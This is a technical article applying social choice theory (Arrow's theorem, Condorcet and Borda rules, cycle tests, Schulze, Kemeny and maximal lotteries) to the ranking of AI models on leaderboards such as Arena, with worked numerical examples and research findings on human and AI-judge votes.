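A comes first in both groups, but B leads A by about 122 points when the platform combines the votes. B met C mostly among programmers, who rate C poorly. Both pairs have 110 votes, so weighting the pairs equally would not help. The platform would have to balance the mix of users or prompts within each pair.

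Finally, a rule is strategy-proof if no voter can get a result they like better by voting against their real opinion. In the five-user example, if two of B's supporters lie and vote for A-copy over A, A's total falls from 7 to 5, and B comes first with 6.

### Arrow's theorem

In 1951, Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for three or more candidates can meet all of these conditions:

- It accepts any combination of individual rankings.
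- It always produces a ranking, possibly with ties.
- It meets unanimity.
- It meets independence of irrelevant alternatives.
- It has no dictator, meaning a voter whose preferences always prevail.

*Dictatorial profiles* (Bonifacio, 2026) gives a recent proof whose central step is easy to follow with three candidates. Suppose a rule that meets independence ranks X above Y above Z, although no voter submitted that ranking. Every voter must then disagree with the result about X and Y, about Y and Z, or about both. Suppose each voter now keeps those two opinions but changes their ranking so that Z is above X. This is always possible; for instance, someone who ranks Y first can submit Y, Z, X. By independence, the rule still ranks X above Y and Y above Z, and therefore X above Z. But every voter now prefers Z to X, so the result violates unanimity. The result must therefore always match some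 voter's ranking, and the rest of the proof shows that it is always the same voter's.

A shorter argument works for any leaderboard that treats all users alike and all models alike. Suppose three users' majority preferences form a cycle, with each majority 2 to 1. Under independence, the rule must treat the three pairs in the same way. It can't rank the majority's choice higher in every pair, or lower in every pair, because the ranking would then be circular. It must therefore treat every 2-to-1 vote as a tie. Now suppose the three users' rankings are ABC, BAC and ACB. A ties with B and B ties with C, so A must tie with C, even though all three users prefer A to C.

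Arrow's theorem still applies when votes are incomplete, because a leaderboard's rule has to work for any pattern of votes, including the case the theorem covers, where everyone compares every pair consistently. The theorem's assumption most open to doubt is that users could have any preferences at all. Suppose users judged models on a single scale, such as answer length, and each liked a model less the further it was from their ideal length. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that with an odd number of voters, majority preferences then never form a cycle. But models also differ in accuracy, tone and coding skill, so a single scale is unlikely to be enough.

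Leaderboard designers therefore have to give up at least one condition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, head-to-head majority voting meets every condition except the requirement that the results always form a ranking. Designers who need a ranking normally have to give up independence.

Giving up independence of irrelevant alternatives may be less of a loss than it sounds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Arrow, Gerry Mackie objected that the axiom excludes information that is relevant in the ordinary sense. For example, it would bar voters' opinions of Ralph Nader from a comparison of George W. Bush and Al Gore, although Nader was also on the ballot. The objection is stronger for leaderboards, because a rule that strictly obeyed independence would have no data for ranking two models that had never been compared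 directly.

### The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem

Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved in the 1970s that strategy-proofness also conflicts with having no dictator. Their theorem covers rules that accept any preferences, always pick a single winner and allow at least three candidates to win. Any such rule either has a dictator or sometimes lets a voter benefit from misreporting their preferences.

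The proof can use Arrow's theorem because strategy-proofness leads to independence, as *Manipulation Can Be Hard in Tractable Voting Systems Even for Constant-Sized Coalitions* (2011) describes. X ranks above Y if X wins when both are moved to the top of every voter's list, with each voter's order between them unchanged. Suppose one voter then rearranges the candidates further down, and the winner switches from X to Y. A voter who prefers Y would gain by making that change, and one who prefers X would gain by undoing it. So under a strategy-proof rule, the winner can depend only on how voters order X and Y. Comparing all pairs in this way gives a ranking that meets independence and unanimity, so by Arrow's theorem there is a dictator.

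The theorem is about picking one winner, but it also applies to a leaderboard if a voter cares only about who comes first. Strategic voting is difficult on Arena because the platform picks the pair and hides the names, and one vote in nine million hardly matters. Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, consider strategy-proofness less pressing when there are very many options and the output is a set of scores. However, they were writing about reward models, which don't give anyone a public first place as a leaderboard does. On a leaderboard, a person who can recognise a model's style and cast thousands of votes is a more serious threat than the single voter in the theorem.

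### Majority winners against merged groups

Condorcet consistency also conflicts with the merging axiom. H. Peyton Young proved in 1975 that scoring rules, which give candidates a fixed number of points for each position on a voter's list, are the only rules that meet the merging axiom, treat all voters equally and all candidates equally, and satisfy a technical condition called continuity. The Borda count is a scoring rule, and no scoring rule always puts a Condorcet winner first.

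A direct proof, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from William Zwicker in its entry on voting methods, needs only nine voters:

| Ranking | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 2 | 1 |
| B, C, A | 2 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 2 | 0 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 2 |

B is the Condorcet winner in the second group, so a Condorcet-consistent rule must pick B there. If B were also among the winners in the first group, the merging axiom would make B the only winner overall. But across all nine voters, A beats both B and C by 5 to 4, so A has to win. B therefore can't be among the first group's winners. The first group is symmetric, so the same argument with the names changed excludes A and C, leaving that group with no winner.

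This matters for a site that publishes separate rankings by language or type of task. Under any Condorcet-consistent rule, a model could come first, or tie for first, in every category and still not come first overall. Readers would probably think that was an error.

Hervé Moulin (1988) proved that with four or more candidates, every Condorcet-consistent rule that picks winners sometimes gives a voter a better result if they don't vote. On a leaderboard, not voting would mean skipping a whole session of comparisons. But a single vote for X over Y can't hurt X under a monotonic rule.

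### Which rules meet which axioms

The table assumes that every voter compares every pair consistently. Copeland's rule counts how many rivals each model beats, Kemeny's chooses the ranking that agrees with the most votes, ranked pairs accepts the largest majorities first, and Schulze's compares chains of majorities. A maximal lottery assigns probabilities to models so that a model drawn from it does not lose on average to any rival.

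| Rule | Condorcet consistency | Independence of clones | Arrow's independence | Monotonicity | Merged groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borda | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Bradley-Terry | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Copeland | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Kemeny | Yes | No | No | Yes | For rankings only |
| Ranked pairs | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Schulze | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Maximal lotteries | Yes | Yes | In a weaker form | No | Yes |

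All seven meet unanimity under these assumptions, and none is strategy-proof.

Ranked pairs and Schulze are the only rules covered here that produce a ranking and meet Condorcet consistency, independence of clones and monotonicity. Tideman designed ranked pairs to meet all three conditions. According to *Cloning in Elections* (2014), the only established rule he found to be independent of clones was the single transferable vote, which is neither monotonic nor Condorcet-consistent. The first version of ranked pairs failed independence of clones in rare cases, which Zavist and Tideman fixed in 1989.

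A developer with several similar entries might also want the ranking to identify the best of them. A stricter axiom, composition consistency, requires that a clone that wins overall would also win if only the clones were compared. *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency* (Berker, Casacuberta and colleagues, 2025) found that most of the clone-independent rules it studied fail this axiom, but one variant of ranked pairs satisfies it.

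Kemeny fails the clone condition because it counts agreements over all pairs, so a duplicated model's contests count twice. It partly avoids the conflict over merged groups, because if the same ranking agrees best with the votes in each of two groups, it also agrees best with all the votes together. The nine voters are not a counterexample to this version of the axiom, because the two groups have no best ranking in common.

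Maximal lotteries avoid the problem in a similar way. In the nine-voter example, the first group's lottery gives each candidate a one-third chance, while the second group's picks B with certainty, so the two groups don't share a result. Maura-Rivero and colleagues cite proofs that maximal lotteries satisfy a probabilistic version of Arrow's independence condition. One consequence is that the lottery remains valid if a model that had no chance of being drawn is removed.

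Maximal lotteries, however, violate monotonicity. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by a margin of 20 points. The maximal lottery gives each model a one-third chance. If A's margin over B grows to 60 points, A's chance falls to 20% and C's rises to 60%, because C beats A. A developer would find it hard to accept that winning more votes had made its model less likely to be chosen.

### Should a Condorcet winner always come first?

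This dispute goes back to the 18th century, when the Marquis de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda disagreed about how to pick a winner. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with 21 voters and four candidates. C is the Condorcet winner because it beats every other candidate head to head, A by 13 to 8, B by 11 to 10 and D by 14 to 7. B loses to C but beats A by 13 to 8 and D by 21 to 0. The Borda count also takes the size of each win into account, so it puts B ahead of C, by 44 points to 38.

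Donald Saari has made the most developed modern case for Borda. He starts from an example of Condorcet's with 81 voters, in which A beats B by 41 to 40 and is the Condorcet winner, but B has the higher Borda count, 109 to 101. Thirty voters divide evenly among the rankings A>B>C, B>C>A and C>A>B, and another three divide evenly among the reverse rankings. Saari argues that each of these groups is symmetric, so its members should cancel out. Of the remaining 48 voters, 28 prefer B to A and 20 prefer A to B. On his view, A is the Condorcet winner only because pairwise majority voting fails to cancel the symmetric groups.

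The argument assumes that the 30 voters cancel out, which Condorcet's supporters deny. These voters are evenly divided over the three candidates as a group, but 20 of them prefer A to B and only 10 prefer B to A. Someone who thinks the choice between A and B should depend on how many people prefer each has no reason to discard them.

Borda's defenders can also weaken Arrow's axiom. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Arrow impossibility theorem* describes a replacement, which Borda meets, that takes account of the intensity of preferences. Saari measures intensity by how many candidates a voter places between the two being compared. In an election with a varied field, someone who puts five candidates between A and B may well care more about the difference than someone who puts them next to each other. But the five-user example shows a weakness in this measure. Borda treats A's two supporters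 as having a stronger preference than B's three because A's supporters place one model, the copy that A's developer added, between A and B, while B's supporters place none.

Relying on majorities also has a statistical disadvantage, because the Condorcet winner is much harder to estimate than average win rate. This matters when the best models are as close as they are on Arena. Suppose a model's true win rate is 51% against each of ten rivals, and each pairing has 1,000 votes. The model will win a majority of the collected votes against any one rival about 74% of the time, but against all ten only about 5% of the time. Its average win rate uses all 10,000 votes and is about two standard errors above 50%.

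These arguments for Borda work best when the list of candidates is a fair sample of the alternatives. If someone is choosing a default model and users would otherwise pick among the listed models at random, average win rate measures the right thing. It is also reasonable for a company comparing ten models internally, since staff can remove near-copies by hand. On a public leaderboard, developers choose which models to submit, so average win rate partly reflects their choices, whereas B's 3-to-2 majority over A stays the same however many copies A's developer adds.

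## Checking whether preferences run in cycles

Direct majorities are an attractive basis for a ranking because adding copies of a model doesn't change them. But majorities can form a cycle, and then no ranking agrees with all of them. How often this happens in real votes matters when choosing a rule. Counting cycles isn't enough to find out, because many of them appear by chance.

### Where cycles come from

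Users who are each consistent can still produce a cycle together. If a third of them rank three models ABC, a third BCA and a third CAB, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. A consistent user can agree with at most two of the three majorities in a cycle like this, so the majorities can't average more than two thirds. If they do, some users contradicted themselves or different users voted on different pairs.

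One person's votes can also form the cycle above. They might rank the models A > B > C for code, B > C > A for translation and C > A > B for letters. If they send equal numbers of each kind of request, their combined votes are cyclic, even though their ranking for each kind stays the same.

A cycle can appear even if everyone agrees on how good every answer is. Suppose each model produces answers of three quality levels, equally often:

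| | Quality of answers | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 4, 9 | 5 |
| B | 1, 6, 8 | 5 |
| C | 3, 5, 7 | 5 |

A's answer is better than B's in five of the nine possible pairings, B's is better than C's in five, and C's is better than A's in five. A vote records which answer was better but not by how much, so models with the same average quality can form a cycle.

Cycles can also arise by chance. If three models are equally good, each of the three pairwise majorities can go either way, which gives eight equally likely combinations. Two of the eight are cycles, so one in four such triples would be cyclic. Ten equally good models form 120 triples, and about 30 of them would be cyclic.

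Small differences in quality do little to prevent chance cycles when votes are few. For three models spaced 10 points apart, with 100 votes on each pair, the chance of a cycle is still about 21%. It falls to about 5% with 1,000 votes per pair and almost to zero with 10,000. Arena's text table averages about 100 votes per pair, and its first ten models span only 26 points. The head-to-head majorities among those models would therefore contain many cycles even if one score per model gave the exact win probability for every pair.

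### Weak and strong transitivity

Statisticians have several conditions for how win rates should fit together. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012), a review of the field, defines three of them. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, they require the following:

| Condition | How often A must beat C |
|---|---|
| Weak stochastic transitivity | At least 50% |
| Moderate stochastic transitivity | At least 60% |
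| Strong stochastic transitivity | At least 70% |
| Bradley-Terry | 78% exactly |

Each condition implies the ones above it, as *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020) sets out. Weak transitivity rules out cycles. When it holds and no pair is exactly even, some ranking agrees with every majority.

Votes can fit Bradley-Terry badly without containing a cycle. In the first example with invented models, A beats B and C by 51 to 49 each, and B beats C by 90 to 10. Weak and moderate transitivity hold, but strong transitivity would require A to beat C at least 90% of the time. The votes of the five users who compared A, B and A-copy also meet the weak condition and fail the strong one. In both cases Bradley-Terry ranks the Condorcet winner second, which is the problem that makes people want a majority rule.

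Weak transitivity is hard to test at the top of a leaderboard, where it matters most. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (2026) notes that the theory behind earlier tests assumes that no pair of items is exactly even. Top models are often close to even, and a tiny change in a win rate between them can create or remove a cycle. Most of these tests also take transitivity as the null hypothesis, so a test that fails to reject it may just have had too few votes.

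### Splitting margins into a ranking part and a cyclic part

A count of cycles treats a 51% majority like a 90% one. The Hodge decomposition uses the size of each margin instead. It looks for scores $s_i$ whose differences come as close as possible to the observed margins $M_{ij}$, by minimising

$$\sum_{i<j} w_{ij}\,(s_i - s_j - M_{ij})^2$$

where $w_{ij}$ is the weight of the pair, such as its number of votes. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) includes this method, called HodgeRank, among the ways to rank AI models. The score differences are the ranking part, and whatever is left over is the cyclic part. With equal weights and a full table, each score is just the sum of the model's margins divided by the number of models. For the first example, in percentage points:

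| Pair | Margin | Ranking part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 2 | −24.7 | 26.7 |
| B over C | 80 | 53.3 | 26.7 |
| C over A | −2 | −28.7 | 26.7 |
| Sum | 80 | 0 | 80 |

*The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) calls the sum of the margins around a triple its curl. Score differences sum to zero around a loop, so the whole curl of 80 comes from the cyclic part. The two parts are orthogonal, so their sums of squares add up to the sum of the squared margins. Here the cyclic part accounts for a third of that total.

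The name "cyclic part" is misleading, because a large cyclic part only means that no set of scores fits the margins well. These votes contain no cycle, since A beats both of its rivals. The cyclic part can also be a large share of the total when the margins are small. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A by 51 to 49 each, the cyclic part is 100% of the total, even though all three contests are nearly tied.

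When some pairs have no votes, the cyclic part can include larger loops as well as triples. *Analysis of the inference of ratings and rankings in complex networks* (2024) separates local cyclic flows from non-local ones. A loop of four models counts as non-local if neither of the pairs that would cut it into triples has votes. This is common on a leaderboard where many pairs of models have no votes.

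A test of Bradley-Terry should apply the decomposition to log odds instead of margins. Suppose A beats B 75% of the time, B beats C 75% and A beats C 90%. Bradley-Terry fits these rates exactly, because the odds are 3, 3 and 9, and 3 × 3 = 9. But the margins are 50, 50 and 80 percentage points, which leaves a curl of 50 + 50 − 80 = 20, while the log odds have zero curl. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) proves that if the compared pairs connect all the models, one score per model can reproduce the odds exactly if and only if the log odds add up to zero around every loop.

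### Running the test

The test starts with the table of margins, excluding pairs with too few votes. With 100 votes, a win rate has a standard error of about 5 points, so a model that wins 53% of them could easily have a true win rate below 50%. Requiring more votes per pair makes the majorities more reliable but leaves fewer complete triples. Whoever runs the test should fix the minimum number of votes before looking at the cycles, then try other minimums to see whether the result holds.

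If every pair of models has a majority, checking every group of three is enough to detect a cycle. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) states that any longer cycle contains a cycle of three. For example, suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A. If C beats A, then A, B and C form a cycle. If A beats C, then A, C and D form a cycle.

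There is also a shortcut for the count, which Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith introduced in 1940. If model $i$ beats $s_i$ of the $n$ models, the number of cyclic triples is

$$T = \binom{n}{3} - \sum_i \binom{s_i}{2}$$

In a triple without a cycle, exactly one model beats the other two, so the sum counts each of these triples once. Four models with 3, 1, 1 and 1 wins form four triples. Three of them have no cycle, so the fourth has one.

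In *Can LLMs Rank?*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) turn the count of cyclic triples into a score called the coefficient of consistency. It is 1 when there are no cycles and 0 when there are as many as possible. In a long list, at most about a quarter of triples can be cyclic. Random choices produce about that many, so they score close to 0.

When some pairs of models have no votes, one can check for cycles only in triples where all three pairs have votes. If a random 40% of pairs have votes, about 6.4% of triples are complete in this way. The share of complete triples that are cyclic is a fair estimate for the whole list only if the missing pairs are random. Arena gives leading models extra battles, so its complete triples probably include more close contests than triples in general, and therefore more cycles.

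The observed number of cycles should be compared with the number expected if one score per model were correct. To estimate the expected number, an analyst can fit Bradley-Terry to the votes, use the fitted scores to simulate new votes with the same number on each pair, and count the cycles again. About a thousand simulations are enough for a clear estimate.

*Beyond Arrow* (2026) treated measures such as accuracy, running time and output length as voters, and searched for cycles among AI models in MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. It found at least one in 51 of 57 subjects. But three voters with random rankings produce a cycle in one of every 18 sets of three models on average, and 30 models form 4,060 such sets. Finding at least one cycle in a search that large is weak evidence that cycles are common.

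Finally, one can check whether allowing for cycles improves predictions. A simple way to allow for them is to give each AI model two extra numbers, $u_i$ and $v_i$, and add $u_i v_j - v_i u_j$ to the log odds that $i$ beats $j$. Three otherwise equal AI models would then form a cycle if their points $(u_i, v_i)$ were evenly spaced around a circle centered at the origin. *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity* (Lee and Chen, 2025) develops a general version, which predicted results better than Bradley-Terry in simulations and on real data. Lee and Chen expect violations of transitivity especially in games that involve several skills or strategies.

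For a leaderboard, the comparison should use votes held out from fitting both methods. Some of these votes should come from pairs that are missing from the training data, since a flexible method can do well on familiar pairs just by memorising their results.

### What human votes show

Xing ran the simulation test on 57,477 Arena battles between 64 models. Xing removed ties (31% of the battles) and then pairs with fewer than 100 remaining votes, which left 32 models, 74 pairs and 15,001 votes. The cyclic part accounted for 4.2% of the variation in log odds. In 2,000 simulations based on fitted Bradley-Terry scores, this share averaged 2.5% and exceeded 3.5% one time in twenty. Under the fitted model, the chance of a share of at least 4.2% was 0.8%.

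So one score per model doesn't describe these votes exactly, but the misfit is small. After allowing for noise, Xing estimated that Bradley-Terry loses about 0.0013 bits per vote, compared with one bit of information in a fair coin flip. An error of about 2 percentage points in each predicted win rate would cause a similar loss. An error that size is enough to pick the wrong favourite between neighbouring models at the top of Arena, where the first model should beat the second 51% of the time. It matters less for the scores, because they combine results against many opponents.

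The finding held when Xing changed the minimum to 50 or 200 votes per pair, but it also depends on how ties are counted. When each tie counted as half a win for both sides, the chance of such a result under Bradley-Terry rose to 6%, and with sparser pairs included, the effect was no longer significant. The simulations also assume that votes are independent. If some people voted many times on the same pair, the results would scatter more than in the simulations, and part of that scatter would look cyclic.

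Xing suggests that limited attention causes the misfit. When a large difference between two answers is hard to notice, the votes can come out nearly even. Suppose A is better than B and B is better than C, but voters can easily see only the difference between B and C. Every majority can then favour the better model while Bradley-Terry still ranks B above A. The first invented example follows this pattern.

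Xing found the largest excess on coding requests, where answers are hard to judge, a smaller one on creative requests and none on mathematics. This fits the theory only loosely, since mathematical answers can also be hard to judge, and there was too little data on each subject for a reliable test. Under the theory, votes between near-copies should also be close to even, because voters should find them the hardest to tell apart. But Bakshi and colleagues found that votes between related models were more lopsided than their scores implied. Xing points out that mixing users and requests can also produce a cyclic part.

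The prediction test gives less cause for worry. Bakshi and colleagues compared Bradley-Terry with several more flexible methods, including one that allows cycles by giving each AI model four extra parameters. Using Arena votes up to August 2024 and a smaller set from 2025, they hid in turn a random fifth of the votes, all the votes on a fifth of the pairs, and the latest votes. The flexible methods reduced the average prediction error by at most 0.02%, and they did worse than Bradley-Terry on pairs whose votes had all been hidden.

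These results are compatible. Xing showed that some misfit exists, and Bakshi and colleagues showed that modelling it hardly improves predictions. Neither result shows that majorities among leading models form a real cycle, and a cyclic part can exist without one. On the evidence so far, cycles are a minor problem for leaderboards based on human votes. A majority-based rule still needs a way to handle them, because small samples will keep producing them. (Neither study covers the models that lead Arena now, and cycles could become more common if developers specialise.)

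### What AI judges show

Cycles are easier to find when an AI model does the judging. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) studied AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which an AI judge compares each model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model. The study used two judges, GPT-4-Turbo and the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo, and showed them each pair of answers in both orders.

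When GPT-4-Turbo compared three models' answers to the same instruction, its preferences were intransitive 4% of the time if the models were far apart in quality and 8% if they were close. GPT-3.5-Turbo's preferences were intransitive 21% to 23% of the time regardless of the gap, near the 25% that coin flips would give. On more than 96% of instructions, swapping the order of the answers changed at least one of GPT-3.5-Turbo's three preferences, so its cycles mostly reflect answer order.

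Position bias doesn't explain all the cycles, because GPT-4-Turbo produced some on instructions where its preferences didn't depend on the order of the responses. Asking it to reason step by step reduced the position bias but increased the number of cycles, and allowing ties increased both.

Nearly all of this inconsistency disappeared when Xu and colleagues averaged over instructions. GPT-4-Turbo's overall preferences among 20 models contained no cycles, though a few appeared when the researchers showed it each pair only once, in a random order. The remaining inconsistency was milder. For example, GPT-4-Turbo, which was also one of the models being judged, tied with GPT-4o, and GPT-4o beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time. GPT-4-Turbo should then also have beaten Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, but it won 72% of the time.

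Even these mild departures can affect the ranking if all models are compared with the same baseline. Xu and colleagues used each of the 20 models as the baseline in turn, and only 20% of the models kept the same place in every ranking. When they instead compared every pair of models and combined the results with Bradley-Terry, the rank correlation with Arena rose from 95.0% to 96.4%, after a correction for answer length. Arena avoids this particular problem because it compares each model with many opponents.

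Pokharel and colleagues tested small open models on decisions where a bad ranking could harm people. Versions of Llama, DeepSeek and Qwen with 7 or 8 billion parameters compared pairs of people seeking housing support or pairs of emergency patients. The coefficient of consistency ranged from 0.79 to 0.93, which means roughly 2% to 5% of triples were cyclic.

That share stayed about the same as the lists grew to as many as 698 households. If the judges had followed Bradley-Terry with evenly spaced scores, it would have fallen towards zero, because nearly all cycles would involve close neighbours, which make up a smaller share of triples in a longer list. The judges must therefore have made some inconsistent choices between households that were far apart in the ranking.

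However, a judge with few cycles isn't necessarily reliable. Llama had the fewest cycles on all four sets of cases. Qwen had the most on three of them, yet its rankings agreed most closely from one run to the next. A judge with a consistent prejudice could also score a perfect 1. These rates don't carry over to human votes, because an AI judge's cycles depend on its own biases and on how the researchers prompt it.

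### What averaging hides

Bradley-Terry can score models as tied when preferences run in a cycle. In the example with three equal groups of users, each model wins 67% of its votes against one rival and 33% against the other. With equal numbers of votes on each pair, all three models get the same score, as they would if nobody could tell them apart. More votes would narrow the error margins in both cases without showing which case was true. But in the first case every user has a clear favourite, and it is useful to know which model that is.

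Averaging across groups can also hide a cycle in one group's preferences. In an example from Khalaf and colleagues, English speakers prefer model 1 to both model 2 and model 3, and model 2 to model 3, each by 80% to 20%. Spanish speakers have the same preferences except that they prefer model 3 to model 1 by 80% to 20%, which creates a cycle. If English speakers cast three quarters of the votes on each pair, model 1 beats model 3 overall with 65% of the vote. The combined results then have no cycle and model 1 wins, although most Spanish speakers prefer model 3 to it.

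Khalaf and colleagues found something similar, though no evidence of a cycle, when they split real Arena votes by language. In the combined votes, the maximal lottery picked Gemini 2.5 Pro with certainty, so no rival had a majority over it. But the model performed noticeably worse in some languages than in others. Separate tables for each language or type of request can reveal such differences, but they have fewer votes per pair, so more of their cycles will be due to chance. Each table needs its own simulation before anyone draws conclusions from its cycles.

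## Ranking by head-to-head majorities instead

A rule based on head-to-head majorities has to produce a result even when the majorities form a cycle. This example has 100 votes on each pair:

| | against A | against B | against C | Total wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60 | 45 | 105 |
| B | 40 | – | 70 | 110 |
| C | 55 | 30 | – | 85 |

A majority of voters prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. A Bradley-Terry fit matches each model's total wins, so it ranks B first, about 12 points above A and 58 above C. The fit predicts that B wins 52% of its votes against A, but B won 40%.

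### Copeland and Kemeny

Copeland's rule gives a model one point for each rival it beats and half a point for each tie. Here every model beats one rival and loses to the other, so all three score one point. The rule treats a 51–49 majority the same as a 90–10 one, so equal scores are common.

Kemeny's rule scores each possible ranking by counting the votes that agree with it. The ranking A, B, C agrees with the 60 votes for A over B, the 70 for B over C and the 45 for A over C, so its score is 175.

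| Ranking | A and B | B and C | A and C | Votes in agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 60 | 70 | 45 | 175 |
| B, C, A | 40 | 70 | 55 | 165 |
| B, A, C | 40 | 70 | 45 | 155 |
| C, A, B | 60 | 30 | 55 | 145 |
| A, C, B | 60 | 30 | 45 | 135 |
| C, B, A | 40 | 30 | 55 | 125 |

Kemeny therefore ranks the models A, B, C. This overrides only the narrowest majority, C's over A.

Checking every ranking is only possible for short lists. Ten models have 3.6 million possible rankings, 20 have about 2.4 quintillion, and for Arena's 427 text models the number has 940 digits. Cleverer algorithms can handle longer lists. If every model in one group beats every model outside it, Kemeny's method always ranks that group above the rest, so an analyst can solve the two groups separately. But no known method is fast on every large table.

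### Ranked pairs and Schulze

Ranked pairs sorts the majorities from widest to narrowest and accepts each one unless it would complete a cycle with those already accepted:

1. B beats C by 40 points. Accept.
2. A beats B by 20 points. Accept.
3. C beats A by 10 points. Reject, because A is already above B and B above C.

The result is A, B, C again.

Schulze's method compares chains of majorities, and a chain is only as strong as its narrowest majority. A has no majority over C, but it beats B with 60 votes and B beats C with 70, so A has a chain of strength 60 to C. These are the strongest chains:

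| | to A | to B | to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| From A | – | 60 | 60, through B |
| From B | 55, through C | – | 70 |
| From C | 55 | 55, through A | – |

A ranks above both B and C by 60 to 55, and B ranks above C by 70 to 55. The number of steps in the algorithm from Schulze (2018), *The Schulze Method of Voting*, grows with the cube of the number of models. For 427 models, that is about 78 million steps, which take a computer about a second. The leading group is the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it. Schulze also proved that adding a model that loses to every member of this group doesn't change the winner. The same is true of ranked pairs, because no model outside the group has a majority over one inside it.

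With three models, Kemeny, ranked pairs and Schulze all drop the narrowest majority in a cycle. With four, they can disagree about whether the same model belongs first or last. Suppose A beats B and C by 50 points each, B and C each beat D by 20, D beats A by 30, and B beats C by 10. Ranked pairs accepts D's majority over A before it reaches the two 20-point majorities, so it ranks the models D, A, B, C. Schulze also puts D first. Kemeny ranks them A, B, C, D, because putting D first would override two 20-point majorities, 40 points in total, while putting D last overrides only one 30-point majority.

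B and C have identical records against A and D, so C looks like a slightly weaker copy of B. Without C, Kemeny would rank the other three models D, A, B. Adding C moves D from first to last, because Kemeny then counts C's win over D as well as B's.

All these rules also require a choice between vote counts and vote shares when some pairs get more votes than others. Election software uses counts, since every voter judges every pair. Suppose a leaderboard collects 1,000 votes between C and A instead of 100, and C still wins 55%. C's majority is now 100 votes, the largest in the first example. If the rules use counts, Kemeny, ranked pairs and Schulze all switch from A, B, C to B, C, A, although nobody's preferences have changed. Using shares avoids this but, like Arena's weights, makes luck in rare pairings matter more.

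### The maximal lottery as a game

In a two-player game, each player secretly names a model. The player whose model wins the head-to-head vote gains the winning margin, and the other loses the same amount. A player who always names A will lose to an opponent who names C, and any other fixed choice in a cycle can be beaten in the same way. A maximal lottery is a set of probabilities for choosing a model at random so that the player does not lose on average, whatever the opponent names. One always exists because the game is zero-sum and symmetric, so neither player can have an advantage.

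With $M_{ij}$ as the margin of model $i$ over model $j$, the task is to find probabilities $p_i$ that add up to 1 and satisfy

$$p_i \geq 0, \qquad \sum_i p_i M_{ij} \geq 0 \quad \text{for every model } j$$

All the conditions are linear, so standard software for linear programs solves the problem quickly even for hundreds of models. In the first example there are three conditions, one for each model the opponent could name:

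- Against A: $-20p_B + 10p_C \geq 0$, so $p_C \geq 2p_B$.
- Against B: $20p_A - 40p_C \geq 0$, so $p_A \geq 2p_C$.
- Against C: $-10p_A + 40p_B \geq 0$, so $4p_B \geq p_A$.

Together they give $4p_B \geq p_A \geq 2p_C \geq 4p_B$, so all four terms must be equal. The lottery therefore picks A with probability 4/7, B with 1/7 and C with 2/7. In any cycle of three, each model's share is proportional to the margin between the other two. A's share is large because C, the model that beats A, loses clearly to B.

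Khalaf and colleagues treat the models with positive probability in at least one maximal lottery as a top tier, which they call the bipartisan set. In this example, the set contains all three models. If there is a Condorcet winner, the set contains only that model.

If a developer adds an exact clone of B, the two can only split B's probability of 1/7, and A and C keep 4/7 and 2/7. The opponent gets the same result against either one, so only their combined probability matters. A clone that does no better than the original against any opponent doesn't affect the other models either, since moving its probability to the original can never make the lottery worse.

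Florian Brandl, Felix Brandt and Hans Georg Seedig proved in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) that maximal lotteries are the only probabilistic rule that satisfies Condorcet consistency, independence of clones and the axiom for merged groups. Their proof represented the electorate by the fraction of voters who held each ranking. Brandl and Brandt extended the main results to a finite number of individual voters in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (2026).

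### From a lottery to a ranking

A leaderboard ranks models, but a maximal lottery only assigns them probabilities. To get a ranking, Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*, compute a maximal lottery, put every model with positive probability on the top level, remove those models and repeat with the rest to form the next level. Within each level, they order the models by probability.

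If the majorities contain no cycles or ties, each round removes one model and the resulting order agrees with every majority. With a cycle, the order within a level can mislead. In the first example, all three models share a level, and sorting them by probability gives A, C, B, even though B beats C 70 to 30. It is safer to publish the level as a tie.

Exact ties cause another problem, because they allow more than one maximal lottery. If two models share a level on their own, they must have tied head to head, and any split between them is valid as long as it doesn't lose on average to another model not yet ranked. Lanctot and colleagues ran the method on eight game-playing programs and 54 Atari games, treating each game as a voter. Two of the programs, A3C and Dueling DDQN, tied in fourth place, and the solver gave A3C 98% and Dueling DDQN 2%. When the researchers added a human player and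 a program that moves at random, A3C got 17% and Dueling DDQN 83%, even though the two programs' results against each other had not changed.

### What happened on Arena's votes

The same paper applied four of these rules to 33,000 Arena conversations from 2023, covering 20 models, with an average of about 170 conversations per pair. GPT-4 beat every other model, so all four rules put it first. Copeland, ranked pairs and Schulze gave the same order, except that Copeland tied ChatGLM and FastChat-T5, while the other two put FastChat-T5 ahead. The rankings mostly agreed with Arena's own Elo ratings.

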